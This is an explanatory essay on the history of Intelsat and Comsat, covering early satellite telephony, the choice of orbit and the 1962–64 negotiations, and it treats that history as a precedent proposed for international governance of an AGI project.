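# Intelsat and the US-led sharing of satellite communications as a precedent for a joint AI project

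## What was Intelsat, and why do people writing about AI discuss it?

Intelsat was an international consortium, later a treaty organization, that owned and ran the first global commercial satellite system from 1964 until its privatization in 2001. The United States led the world in communications satellites when it founded Intelsat with mostly allied countries. The American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes and the job of managing the system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Intelsat's history is relevant because any such project would raise the question of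 whether a country with a technological lead can share ownership and control with others and still remain dominant.

### Overseas telephone calls around 1960

In 1960 a telephone call across an ocean traveled by radio or undersea cable, and neither could carry many calls at once. Commercial service between New York and London began in 1927 over a single radio circuit, which could carry one conversation at a time. Britain and the United States at first exchanged about 2,000 calls a year, and *Global Telephone Calls For All* (Hay 2014) gives the 1928 price as £9 for three minutes. By early 1963, according to *The Telstar Experiment* (Dickieson 1963), about 240 radio circuits connected the United States to 140 countries, an average of fewer than two per country. There was little prospect of adding many more, because the short-wave band had too little room for the growing traffic. The physics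 of short-wave radio also limited how clear and reliable a call could be.

Cables gave better calls, and the first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, opened in September 1956. It took three years to build and cost £12.5 million. It had 36 circuits, 30 to the United States and six to Canada, and carried about 220,000 calls between Britain and the United States in its first year. Other cables followed, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission estimates that in the early 1960s cables still offered only a few hundred circuits between North America and all of Europe. Calls also remained expensive. According to COMSAT (1978), a call from New York to London cost $12 before the first commercial satellite, more than $100 in today's money.

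In most countries a single organization ran both the national telephone network and the overseas links. In the United States this was AT&T, a federally regulated private company that owned most of the domestic service and handled almost all outgoing international calls. Elsewhere it was usually a state body, often the one that also delivered the mail, such as the General Post Office in Britain or the Bundespost in West Germany. In Japan, one of the exceptions, a private company called KDD handled overseas calls. Pelton, who worked for Comsat and then for Intelsat, recalls in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that people at the time regarded all these operators as natural monopolies, because a second supplier would only duplicate expensive equipment and push up costs.

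A company building an overseas link needed a partner at the other end. AT&T could bring a call to the British coast, but only the Post Office could connect it to a British telephone. So AT&T, the Post Office and the Canadian overseas operator built TAT-1 together, and the three countries shared its revenue, which was about £2 million in the first year.

Satellites did not remove this dependence. AT&T built Telstar, an experimental satellite, at its own expense and reimbursed the American space agency, NASA, for the rocket that put it into orbit in July 1962. Before the launch, AT&T had discussed its plans in detail with the telephone authorities in Britain, France and West Germany, and all three decided to build ground stations. On the first usable pass, the French station received picture and sound perfectly. The British station picked up the signal but could not use it because its antenna's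 polarization was reversed, and had to wait for a later pass. Radio frequencies also had to be negotiated. Governments had already assigned the range most suitable for satellites to services on the ground, and Dickieson described the international question of how to fit satellites in as unresolved.

### Medium-altitude and geostationary satellites

A communications satellite of this kind is a relay. Microwaves can carry large numbers of calls, or a television channel, but they travel in straight lines, so the curve of the earth blocks them over an ocean. A satellite in view of both shores can receive the signal from one, amplify it and send it down to the other. John Pierce, of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked through the economics in the mid-1950s. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, Pierce estimated that one satellite might carry 1,000 calls at a time. The TAT-1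 cable was to carry 36 and cost $30–50 million, so Pierce wondered whether a satellite would be worth a billion dollars.

The number of satellites a system needs, and the kind of antennas, depend largely on how high the satellites fly. At a medium altitude of several thousand miles, a satellite circles the earth faster than the earth turns, so it moves across the sky. Two stations can use it only while both have it in view. Continuous service requires a series of satellites, and antennas that can follow one across the sky and pick up the next before the first sets. For Telstar, Bell engineers built a horn-shaped antenna at Andover, Maine, with an opening of 3,600 square feet and an inflated cover to keep off the snow. One aim of the experiment was to learn how to point the antenna's very narrow beam accurately enough.

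Science News' *Science Past from the issue of October 22, 1960* reprinted the cost estimate that AT&T gave the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for a system of this type. Fifty satellites would provide telephone and television service worldwide for $170 million, with $100 million spent on the satellites and $70 million on the ground stations. Thirty satellites linking America, Europe and Hawaii would cost $82 million. Other accounts of AT&T's plans give larger numbers, such as SpaceNews' report of 50 to 100 satellites and about 25 ground stations.

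A geostationary satellite flies much higher, about 36,000 km above the equator. At that height it circles the earth in the time the earth takes to turn once, so it appears to stand still, and an antenna on the ground can stay pointed at it. Each satellite covers nearly a third of the earth's surface, so three of them, over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, can serve almost every inhabited place.

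But engineers in the early 1960s had serious objections. Their rockets could barely reach the orbit, and the satellite would need a sophisticated control system to hold its place. The signal would take about a quarter of a second to go up and come back down, which would make conversation awkward. According to Invention & Technology, the long path would also make the natural echo on a telephone line clearly audible, and AT&T's engineers at the time saw no way to suppress it.

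The choice of orbit stayed open for several years. The US Defense Department canceled its own geostationary project, Advent, in 1962, and many took this as the end of the idea. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Astronautics (1962) began hearings that September on the advantages and disadvantages of each orbit. Doubts about the geostationary approach eased in July 1963, when Syncom 2, a small satellite that Hughes Aircraft had built for NASA, reached the higher orbit and relayed a voice channel across the Atlantic. Medium altitude had also shown a weakness. Telstar passed repeatedly through a belt of radiation around the earth, and by February 1963 it had stopped responding to commands, probably because the radiation had damaged its transistors.

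The higher, geostationary orbit removed the need for tracking machinery and additional antennas, but earth stations were still expensive at first. Early satellites transmitted with as little as one watt, so a station might need a dish 100 feet across and an amplifier cooled to very low temperatures to pick up the signal. Whalen puts the cost at up to $10 million. Prices fell sharply later, as satellites became more powerful and their beams better focused, and by 1990 an ordinary station had a 15-foot dish that cost about $30,000.

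Intelsat owned only part of this equipment. The founding treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), used the term "space segment" for the satellites and the facilities that track and control them. The members owned the space segment jointly. Each country was responsible for its own earth stations, which send calls up to the satellites and receive calls from them, but Intelsat had to approve a station before it could use the satellites. A country that wanted both a say in the system and a direct connection to it therefore had to pay for a share of the space segment and for a station of its own.

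### Members, shares and votes

Comsat, short for the Communications Satellite Corporation, was a private company that Congress authorized in 1962 to establish a global satellite system in cooperation with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors.

Intelsat rested on two agreements, both opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Governments joined the first and were called parties. Each party either signed the second agreement itself or named a telecommunications operator, public or private, to do so. The signer, called the signatory, invested the money, owned a share of the satellites and cast the votes. The signatories included the Postmaster General for Britain, the Bundespost for West Germany, KDD for Japan and Comsat for the United States.

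Every signatory had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat's quota was 61.0, followed by Britain's at 8.4 and France's and West Germany's at 6.1 each. Vatican City had the smallest, at 0.05. (Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1, which appears to be a slip, since the quotas in the treaty's annex add up to 100 only with 61.0.) If each country had had one vote, the United States would have had only one of 19. Even with its weighted vote, Comsat needed some votes from other members for the most important decisions.

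The Interim Communications Satellite Committee, in which the signatories voted, governed Intelsat until 1973. The treaty made Comsat, an American company, the manager that designed, bought and operated the satellites under the Committee's direction. Comsat was therefore both the largest owner of the system and the contractor that ran it.

Counts of the founding members vary. The annex set aside quotas for 19 countries, but according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), only 15 signed at the outset. The agreement took effect immediately for 11 of them. Membership passed 100 in 1977.

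The 1964 agreements are usually called the interim agreements because they were provisional. They required the members to work out a permanent settlement, which became the definitive agreements. These opened for signature in 1971 and came into force in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and set a date for the end of Comsat's management. Both sets of agreements upheld the principle of a single global system, meaning that one jointly owned system should carry the world's commercial satellite traffic, though the definitive agreements included a procedure for setting up separate systems.

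### Timeline

The earlier dates below follow the chronologies of Whalen and COMSAT. The Intelsat dates from 1973 to 2001 come from Forethought, and the last date comes from Pelton.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| August 1962 | President Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act, which authorizes Comsat |
| August 1964 | The interim agreements create Intelsat |
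| April 1965 | Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, goes into orbit with 240 telephone circuits |
| July 1969 | Service over the Indian Ocean completes global coverage, days before the moon landing |
| February 1973 | The definitive agreements come into force |
| 1979 | The transition from Comsat's management to Intelsat's own ends |
| 1988 | TAT-8, the first fiber-optic telephone cable across the Atlantic, enters service |
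| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |
| July 2025 | SES, a rival satellite operator based in Luxembourg, completes its purchase of Intelsat |

### How the case entered the AI debate

People discussing how several countries might build AGI together had mostly looked to two other precedents: the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. In March 2025 MacAskill and Hadshar, writing for the research organization Forethought, offered Intelsat as a commercial alternative. They reasoned that AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses, so a weapons program or a scientific laboratory is an imperfect guide to how countries might own and run it. Satellite communication was also a business, with paying customers and returns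 on investment, and governments valued it for prestige and defense. MacAskill and Hadshar thought Intelsat deserved a place beside the other two precedents but did not rank it clearly above them, and they took no position on whether countries should build AGI jointly at all.

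## Why did the United States share a technology it led?

How useful Intelsat is as a precedent depends partly on why the United States created it. Forethought argues that the United States had the technology and the money to build a global system alone, that foreign governments put no substantial pressure on it, and that it chose a joint system because sharing served its interests better. Documents from 1961 to 1964 support part of this argument. No other country could have stopped the United States from launching satellites. But an American system could not have delivered a call abroad without foreign earth stations and telephone operators, and American officials knew this before Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962.

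### From AT&T's plan to the policy of July 1961

In 1960, AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch an experimental satellite, which it planned to follow quickly with a working system. The request surprised the government, which, according to Whalen, had no policy for handling it. The Eisenhower administration was willing to leave the field to industry. In its last budget, it provided no government money for research on communications satellites and relied on a private company to invest $10 million instead.

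The budget did not name the company, but officials understood it to be AT&T. Edward Welsh ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, a group of senior officials that advised the president. By his account in Safely (1984), *Interview with Edward C. Welsh*, he feared that the arrangement would give AT&T a monopoly with no provision for regulating it, and around 23 March 1961 he recommended to the new president, John F. Kennedy, that the government pay for the research itself.

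Three weeks later the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Within two days Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, dates Kennedy's written request to Vice President Lyndon Johnson to 20 April and Johnson's reply to 28 April. Between those dates, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote to Johnson that communications satellites offered the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR." Satellite communications was one of the few areas of space technology in which the United States was already ahead. Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. On 25 May Kennedy proposed both to Congress and asked for an extra $50 million for communications satellites.

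Kennedy ordered a study of the policy in June. In his *Letter to the Vice President on the Need for Developing Operational Communications Satellites* (1961), he asked for a system that would serve other nations as well as the United States, especially those in the Western Hemisphere and newly developing countries. He also wanted close cooperation with other countries and their communications systems. Foreign participation was therefore part of the assignment before anyone had decided who would own the satellites. Welsh gathered officials from ten agencies and drafted a policy, which Kennedy issued on 24 July. It favored private ownership under government regulation and invited all nations to take part.

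In December 1961 the United States took the idea to the United Nations. On 20 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1721, which the Soviet Union co-sponsored. Part D endorsed satellite communication on a global and nondiscriminatory basis. The resolution left open who would own the system, but it publicly committed the United States to global access. American negotiators still listed it among the foundations of their policy in 1964.

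### The dispute over ownership

Accounts differ on which departments wanted public ownership. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred a private system in 1961 because it feared public ownership would require slow legislation. The State Department wanted public ownership so it could negotiate with foreign governments, and because it thought a public system would look better abroad. The Justice Department also wanted public ownership because it was concerned about monopoly.

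Welsh, who drafted the administration's bill at the end of that year, remembered a different division. He told Safely that Defense and State were satisfied with his draft and that Justice was particularly pleased. He said the resistance came from NASA and the FCC, which wanted only carriers (companies, such as AT&T, that transmit calls and messages for the public) to own the new company. The two accounts probably describe different stages. Officials discussed government ownership in 1961, but Welsh's group dropped it, partly because it was sure Congress would reject it. After that, the argument was about who could buy shares. Welsh was also describing his own work more than twenty years later, and he got at least one detail wrong. He recalled that Kennedy lowered the share price before sending the bill to Congress, but the bill as introduced still set a minimum of $1,000.

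The carriers' best argument was about how regulators set telephone charges. A regulated company could charge enough to earn a fair return on its investment, known as its rate base. If carriers owned the satellites, they could add the cost to their rate base and spread the losses of the early years over all their international customers. A separate company might have to charge very high prices at first. Kennedy acknowledged some merit in this in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962), which accompanied the bill in February. But the new company would be a "government-created monopoly" using technology that the federal government had helped to develop, and he thought it wrong to exclude other investors. His bill therefore offered voting shares to anyone, and non-voting shares that carriers could include in their rate base.

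AT&T was not satisfied, and in March its executive vice president, James Dingman, told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that only carriers should own the company (*Communications Satellites*, 1962). If the public could buy voting shares, he said, there might be too few buyers, or control might pass to investors who knew nothing about communications and wanted a quick profit. Senator Robert Kerr had already proposed a company owned entirely by carriers, while Senator Estes Kefauver sponsored a bill for government ownership, as SpaceNews notes.

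The compromise passed the House by 354 votes to 9 and the Senate by 66 to 11. The table compares Kennedy's bill with the law Congress enacted, the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*.

| | Kennedy's bill, February 1962 | The Act, August 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Voting shares for anyone, non-voting shares for carriers | One class of voting shares, half of them reserved for carriers |
| Initial price | At least $1,000 | At most $100 |
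| Board | 9 to 13 directors, elected by holders of voting shares | 15 directors: six elected by carriers, six by other shareholders, three appointed by the president with the Senate's consent |
| Limit on one shareholder's votes | Two directors | Three directors for a carrier |
| Negotiations with foreign operators | State Department conducts or supervises them | Comsat conducts them, State Department advises |

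Because of the limit on votes, AT&T could not control the board no matter how many of the carriers' shares it bought. Carriers also could not count their voting shares in their rate base, so they lost the financial advantage Kennedy's bill had offered. According to Welsh, the three directors appointed by the president were Kerr's idea. Welsh opposed them because they made it less clear that Comsat was a private company.

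Congress nevertheless gave the government considerable power over Comsat. The president approved its articles of incorporation and could supervise its relations with foreign governments, to keep them consistent with American foreign policy. He also had to ensure that other countries could participate in the system. The FCC approved the technical characteristics of the satellites, regulated Comsat's charges and had to authorize any shares after the first issue. NASA provided launches at Comsat's expense. If Comsat acted against the purposes of the Act, the attorney general could take it to court.

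The Act also barred foreigners from holding more than 20% of the shares outside the carriers' half and required every director to be an American citizen. Other countries could not get a substantial stake in the satellites by buying Comsat stock, so joint ownership would require a separate international arrangement.

### Prestige, monopoly and the need for partners

Congress declared that the United States would establish the system in cooperation with other countries, but did not specify whether those countries would own any of the satellites. Welsh acknowledged to Safely that the drafters had not worked out whether foreign countries would own part of the system or only their ground stations. In his *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act* (1962), Kennedy described Comsat as the operator of the "United States portion" of the system, which implied that other countries would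 have portions too. An explanation of American policy therefore has to cover both why the United States involved other countries and why it shared ownership with them.

Prestige explains much of the government's interest. Rusk's memo concerned the contest with the Soviet Union, and Kennedy told Congress in his February 1962 letter that the system would demonstrate American leadership in space and a willingness to share its benefits. Whalen emphasizes this motive in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*. He finds that AT&T and Hughes Aircraft developed most of the technology privately and that a market existed before the government stepped in. In his view, the government intervened to show that the United States was in the space race and that its spending on space would have practical results.

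As part of the same effort, the United States sought influence in poorer countries. Forethought says the aims were to keep these countries from becoming communist, spread American culture, and draw their economies away from the former colonial powers. The public documents are milder but consistent with an interest in such countries. The Act required "care and attention" to providing service to less developed areas, and George McGhee, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that satellites could provide direct links with the new nations of Africa and Asia. These aims help explain why the government insisted on global coverage even though most traffic ran between rich countries.

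Prestige is a less convincing explanation for joint ownership, because the United States could have gained much of it from an American-owned system that served every country on equal terms. Even a private satellite had some diplomatic value. In his *Statement by the President on the Telstar Communications Satellite* (1962), the day after AT&T's Telstar went into orbit, Kennedy praised it as an example of cooperation between government and business and spoke of greater understanding among peoples.

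Fear of an AT&T monopoly explains the creation of Comsat better than it explains Intelsat. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Act was "aimed squarely at AT&T," because the Kennedy administration believed that the company would squeeze out its competitors. Welsh's objections in March 1961 and the limits on carriers' votes support this reading. But the government could have dealt with AT&T without bringing in foreign owners, by creating an American competitor or regulating AT&T more closely.

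AT&T also planned to have foreign partners. It was about to lay another cable to Europe, and the British Post Office would own half of it. Dingman told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that the overseas operators would have to agree to the satellites' technical characteristics because they were going to be "part owners" of the system. Without Intelsat, AT&T would therefore probably have shared ownership of a satellite system with foreign operators and negotiated the terms itself, with less government involvement.

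Forethought also argues that AT&T would have served only the developed world, but this is less certain than Forethought suggests. The company had less commercial reason to serve poorer countries, and the cheaper of the plans it gave the FCC in 1960 covered only America, Europe and Hawaii. But its larger plan was for worldwide service, and Dingman testified that satellites were especially suited to developing areas. He had an obvious interest in telling Congress this, so his testimony does not settle what AT&T would have built.

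The commercial and practical reasons for cooperation were already prominent in the spring of 1962, when McGhee gave the same House committee what he called "commonsense considerations." He said the satellites would mainly connect the United States with other countries, so those countries had to agree to the arrangements. Much of the traffic would not involve the United States at all. Other governments would want a voice in running something so important to them, and would help pay for it. A committee of American carriers had already reported that foreign operators would insist on owning their ground stations, and that many wanted a substantial stake in the satellites too.

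Radio frequencies also gave other governments influence. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, had 115 members and associate members and planned a 1963 conference to assign frequencies for space communication. As Forethought notes, each country, including developing countries, had one vote there. McGhee advised that the United States would win their support more easily if they felt they would share in the system and benefit from it.

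Officials held a similar view two years later. In a paper for a February 1964 meeting with the Europeans, which appears in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that some form of European participation was desirable "for a commercially viable system." They also thought American bargaining power might be at its peak, because the United States had a monopoly on launch rockets and the satellite technology. They expected that European countries would need at least several years to launch communications satellites with their own rockets, and many years to launch a competitive system.

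The same paper shows that several European countries had shown interest in renting channels on the first satellite instead of investing in it. State Department officials noted that renting would be easier to negotiate and would leave the Americans with the most managerial control. But the government and Comsat had originally considered only European investment, and the officials were prepared to return to that plan if the Europeans wanted it.

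Forethought is therefore right that the United States was not forced into joint ownership in 1962. It had no foreign competitor, though Forethought accepts that the need for ground stations made some negotiation inevitable. The United States could have built and launched satellites alone, but running an international telephone service required other countries' cooperation. Joint ownership was one way to obtain that cooperation, and it also spread the cost and supported the American claim to be sharing space technology with the world.

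### Who chose the geostationary orbit?

Forethought also argues that this period shows a multilateral project can steer a technology in a better direction. It says AT&T would have built a medium-altitude system, whereas the US government successfully pushed for geostationary satellites, partly because the military wanted them. Geostationary satellites did win, and public money helped. But there is little historical evidence that the military pushed Comsat toward them, and the international partners had no vote when Comsat ordered the first one.

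The successful design came from Hughes Aircraft, a California defense company. One of its largest radar projects, for a plane meant to intercept Soviet bombers, lost its purpose in the late 1950s when the Soviet Union turned to missiles. The head of the radar department asked his engineers to find other work for the staff. Rosen recalls in *Syncom* that he and his colleagues took up the problem, and their work led to a small satellite for the higher orbit. Whalen notes in *That's As High As It Will Ever Get* that Hughes at first paid for the work itself. NASA then gave Hughes a contract without inviting competing bids.

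NASA supported medium-altitude satellites as well as Hughes's orbit, and by the middle of 1961 it had hired the electronics company RCA to build one, called Relay. The first Syncom failed in early 1963, but Syncom 2 succeeded that July. It circled the earth once a day, but its orbit was tilted, so it appeared from the ground to move north and south. Syncom 3 was the first satellite in a true geostationary orbit. NASA launched it on 19 August 1964, one day before the Intelsat agreements opened for signature, and it carried live television of the Tokyo Olympics to the United States, according to Quest (2025).

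The military's preference changed from geostationary to medium-altitude satellites. Forethought's claim fits the period before 1962, when the Defense Department canceled Advent, its own geostationary project. By April 1963 the department was planning a medium-altitude system instead. Representative Chet Holifield, whose subcommittee had held long hearings, described the plan in a May 1964 letter to President Johnson, since published by the State Department. He warned that if Comsat chose synchronous satellites, "the military specifications will not be met."

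Holifield was arguing against a plan for the military to share Comsat's satellites, so he had reason to stress its difficulties. But other officials described the same preference. In March 1964 the State Department's legal adviser discussed the military possibly using half of a system of 24 medium-altitude satellites. That summer James O'Connell, Johnson's adviser on telecommunications, wrote that the military was offering Comsat and its partners financial and other inducements to adopt the type of system it wanted. The military did make some use of the higher orbit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spin Doctors* records that a Navy antenna in California relayed signals from Syncom 3 until 1966. But while Comsat was choosing its first satellite, the Defense Department was pressing for a medium-altitude system.

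Comsat chose the orbit for its global system in stages. In early 1964 it planned to put a limited system into service over the North Atlantic in 1965 and to decide on the orbit for the global system that September. For the first stage it ordered Early Bird, a direct descendant of Syncom, from Hughes. It placed the order before the interim agreements of August 1964 gave its foreign partners any votes. According to Whalen, geostationary satellites became the only choice in 1965, the year Early Bird launched. Hughes also supplied the satellites for the second system, and TRW, another American company, supplied those for the third.

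Cost was one reason. Comsat had raised $200 million from investors, thought to be enough for a system of dozens of medium-altitude satellites, and AT&T and RCA jointly offered it a design combining the best features of Telstar and Relay. Whalen reports that Comsat turned the offer down partly because of cost. A geostationary system needed only a few satellites, and Syncom had shown that the orbit was usable. Commercial operators used no other orbit until the 1990s.

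Government policy may still have affected the outcome. NASA paid for Syncom's development when AT&T's engineers favored lower orbits, and the Act created a buyer that was free to reject AT&T's design. If AT&T had been the only buyer, it would probably have started with its own satellites. Geostationary satellites might have followed anyway, since Hughes had teamed up in the early 1960s with another telephone company, GTE, to build and operate a global system.

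Political control could also hold the technology back. Wasserman (1979), in *Satellite communications*, argues that from 1961 to 1971 the US government, the American carriers and the European governments kept to a compromise under which they developed satellites quickly enough to discourage rival systems, but limited what the satellites could do to protect existing businesses and their own control.

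## How was an international agreement reached in two years?

When Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, the US government had no proposal for how other countries would share in owning or running the system. Two years later, on 20 August 1964, the interim agreements were ready to sign. The negotiators managed this largely by keeping the group small and postponing the question that divided them most, who would control the system permanently.

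### The first talks

In September 1962, weeks after the Act, Britain and Canada sent the State Department a joint note asking for exploratory talks. William Gilbert Carter was then the only official in the department who worked full time on space communications. In Seavey (1985), *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, he recalls that some colleagues wanted to refuse because they did not know what to say. He says he replied that the United States had presented the system as something every country would share, so it could hardly decline to discuss it. According to Slotten, officials met on 18 September to consider the request, and the talks took place in Washington on 29–31 October.

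Carter wrote the American position paper, and about 14 agencies approved it. In it, the United States offered other countries a chance to own part of the satellites, join in decisions and compete for contracts, but also said it wanted to move quickly. Carter thought the agencies approved the paper because the subject was so new that they had not yet formed fixed views. He believed it was the last paper on the subject that all of them approved for at least two years.

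Britain was also considering its own system. According to Hansard (1963), the record of British parliamentary debates, the Postmaster General said in February 1963 that the government was still deciding its policy, and a House of Commons motion in March called for a British and Commonwealth satellite.

After the October talks, the British delegation offered to report on them to the European postal and telephone administrations, which were about to meet in Germany. The Americans declined because Carter feared that Britain would become America's spokesman and that other governments would suspect a special deal. Instead, he and a colleague spent more than two weeks touring Western Europe to explain the American position. Foreign ministries began to take an interest in what had been the telephone administrations' business, and Carter believed the tour also taught the Europeans that the United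 States could divide them by negotiating with each country separately.

### Why the Europeans negotiated as a bloc

Philip Graham, Comsat's first chairman and the publisher of the Washington Post, wanted to deal with countries one at a time. AT&T and the other carriers had always arranged their cables that way, and they did not want diplomats involved. Graham wrote to the secretary of state to complain about Carter's tour. Leonard Marks, one of Comsat's original directors, recalled in Seavey (1985), *Interview with Leonard Marks*, that Graham's idea never became company policy, although Comsat came back to it in 1964.

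Forethought says the European governments first considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realized that their technology was not good enough. They decided instead to seek the best terms they could get from the United States. After meetings in May, July and November 1963, they had a committee that could negotiate for all of them.

Some of them wanted to protect their undersea cables, while others would have preferred a regional network, according to *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, Siddiqi's (2025) review of Slotten's history. But Britain and France kept the group together. In March 1964 a British diplomat told an American official that the two governments agreed on every point, and that at the highest levels they considered the political stake "enormous."

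The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia, which Forethought describes as a counterweight to the Europeans. Carter and Comsat officials held separate talks with the Japanese and the Australians in Tokyo.

### The bargain over control

The Americans first met the whole European group in Rome on 10 February 1964. The European Conference on Satellite Communications, which represented 22 governments, had invited the United States and Canada. The American delegation had instructions to explore views but no authority to agree to anything.

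Its position paper, which the State Department has published, set out what each side was likely to want. The Europeans knew that the United States would dominate the system for the next few years. The paper predicted that they would mainly want to make sure this did not last, so they would press for assurances about the permanent organization. Such assurances might be "the price that they demand" for letting Comsat manage the system in the meantime.

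In the interim agreements of August 1964, the United States immediately secured a majority of the votes and the role of manager for Comsat. In return, it promised to negotiate a permanent settlement in which every member would have a say. When Seavey asked why the United States gave up permanent control, Carter said the simple answer was "to get agreement." The Europeans had begun to plan their own rockets and satellites. Carter said they feared permanent domination by American technology, and that the word "interim" reassured them because they would be further along when the talks reopened. Comsat expected that if it ran the system well, the other members would let it keep a leading role.

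Forethought describes this as a trade of long-term influence for speed and early control. That describes the result fairly, but the position paper suggests that American officials had hoped for more. In a passage about the permanent arrangements, it notes that American bargaining power might be at its peak. The officials wanted to learn what the Europeans had in mind so they could draft their own proposals and take advantage of the American monopoly while it lasted.

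They had made little progress on those proposals by February 1964, and Comsat planned to have a satellite in service the next year. Settling the permanent organization first would probably have delayed the satellite. Forethought also reports that American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible, which again suggests that they gave up long-term control reluctantly.

### Comsat's wish for separate talks

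In Rome the Europeans proposed sending a delegation to the United States in mid-March or early April, and the Americans agreed. Comsat then changed its mind. It was about to sell shares to the public and did not want to negotiate with the European Conference as a body. On 5 March Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote to the Europeans' spokesman, the Italian ambassador Egidio Ortona, to suggest informal talks with individual countries. Ortona answered on 14 March that the Europeans were "determined to negotiate in common."

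Chayes reported that the Europeans were irritated, but he hesitated to put pressure on Comsat. If the State Department forced the company to negotiate, the department would be blamed for the outcome, and most of Congress wanted it to be involved as little as possible. A week later the Americans gave way. Chayes told the Europeans that a delegation would arrive on 6 April and meet them in any city they chose.

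The Europeans could hold out because Comsat needed their telephone traffic. Marks told Seavey that the bankers among Comsat's founders had wanted Comsat to launch the satellites alone and tell other countries the rates. He objected that "it takes two to communicate," and AT&T, which had long experience with foreign operators, supported him. In June 1964, Comsat raised enough money to build the whole system. Carter thought the size of the share issue was partly a negotiating tactic, because it let Comsat tell the British that it did not need their money. But he also said the system would not have been economically viable without broad agreement with the Europeans.

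Comsat and the State Department also disagreed about who should speak for the United States. Having two agreements, one for governments and one for operators, made this easier to settle. In the joint American delegation, a government official usually led discussion of the governments' agreement, and John Johnson of Comsat led discussion of the operators' agreement.

The arrangement nearly broke down before a drafting session in London, when Comsat's chairman, by then Leo Welch, refused to send anyone unless Johnson headed the delegation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, was reviewing Comsat's share prospectus at the time. Carter, Chayes and Deputy Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach drafted a comment telling the regulator that there was no prospect of an international agreement because Comsat was refusing to continue the talks. They read it to Welch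 over the phone, and he backed down.

Welch did get his way on whether all the members would meet regularly. The Europeans wanted such a meeting, with an equal voice for each country, but Comsat would not accept one, even as a place to air complaints. Carter came to think that it would have taken some of the pressure off the later renegotiation.

Carter and his colleagues had hoped to finish by the end of June, but the final conference met in Washington in July. On 23 July, four weeks before the signing, British officials there were still reporting to London on the voting procedure.

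### Who was left out?

Forethought says the US government decided within a month of the Act to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. Carter explained that the Americans did not want each country to have one vote, as it would in a UN body, and that he and his colleagues thought such a body would become a "debating society" that went on for years without agreement. A few State Department officials did favor such a forum. Others, according to Forethought, feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to delay the system.

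The Americans therefore began with the countries whose traffic would pay for the satellites, first Western Europe and Canada, and later Japan and Australia. They expected developing countries to accept the terms afterward. The Europeans had little reason to object. Slotten points out that Western Europe gained more from weighted voting than most of the world did, and that Britain saw a model in the International Monetary Fund, where a country's votes depend largely on its financial contribution.

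The United States still needed developing countries' votes at the International Telecommunication Union's conference on radio frequencies, which met in Geneva in autumn 1963. The American delegation worried that developing countries would see no reason to set frequencies aside for a system they might never use, and that the Europeans might delay the decision while they caught up technically.

During the conference, the Americans invited delegates to telephone their UN ambassadors in New York through the experimental satellite Syncom. The calls went by landline to a Navy ship in Spain and then up to the satellite. Carter believed these calls won the argument for the geostationary orbit, because the delegates could hear that the quality was acceptable. The conference assigned enough frequencies for a commercial system.

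Developing countries thus helped to decide which frequencies the satellites could use, but most had no part in the talks about who would own the satellites. Siddiqi reports that many developing countries had resisted the American request for frequencies and that American officials lobbied hard to change their votes. He thinks Slotten is too generous about American motives, and that one could also see the promises to poorer countries as small favors in return for rules that would keep the United States dominant for decades.

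Countries that did not join could still get service by leasing channels. But only 19 countries had signed by the end of 1964, according to Johnson's *Statement by the President Giving Highlights of His Report on Communications Satellites*, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

### The Soviet talks

The United States had repeatedly invited the Soviet Union to discuss the system, starting in February 1963. It hoped that the Soviet Union would join, but its policy was not to wait. The Soviet government agreed to discuss the system in February 1964, the month of the Rome meeting.

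Chayes suspected that the negotiations with the Europeans had prompted the change. On 30 March he recommended holding the talks in June, because by then those negotiations should have advanced far enough that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal." In other words, the Soviet Union would see the plan too late to change it much. In April a Soviet diplomat told Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, that he had heard the talks with Europe described as a "telephone war." Charyk assured him that the Europeans were very interested.

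The two sides met in Geneva on 15 June. Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences led a delegation of six. He said his country did not yet have a communications satellite but expected to build one. Comsat presented its technical plans in the morning and the proposed organization in the afternoon.

The Soviet delegates objected that the plan gave the United States majority control on the basis of telephone traffic and took little account of television. They also called it discriminatory, because countries that did not join within six months would have to accept terms set by the governing committee, and some could not yet afford to join. They said this violated the 1961 UN resolution on nondiscriminatory access. Chayes answered that neither the agreements nor American law would allow the committee to impose onerous terms. The Americans ended the day by saying that a country that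 had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

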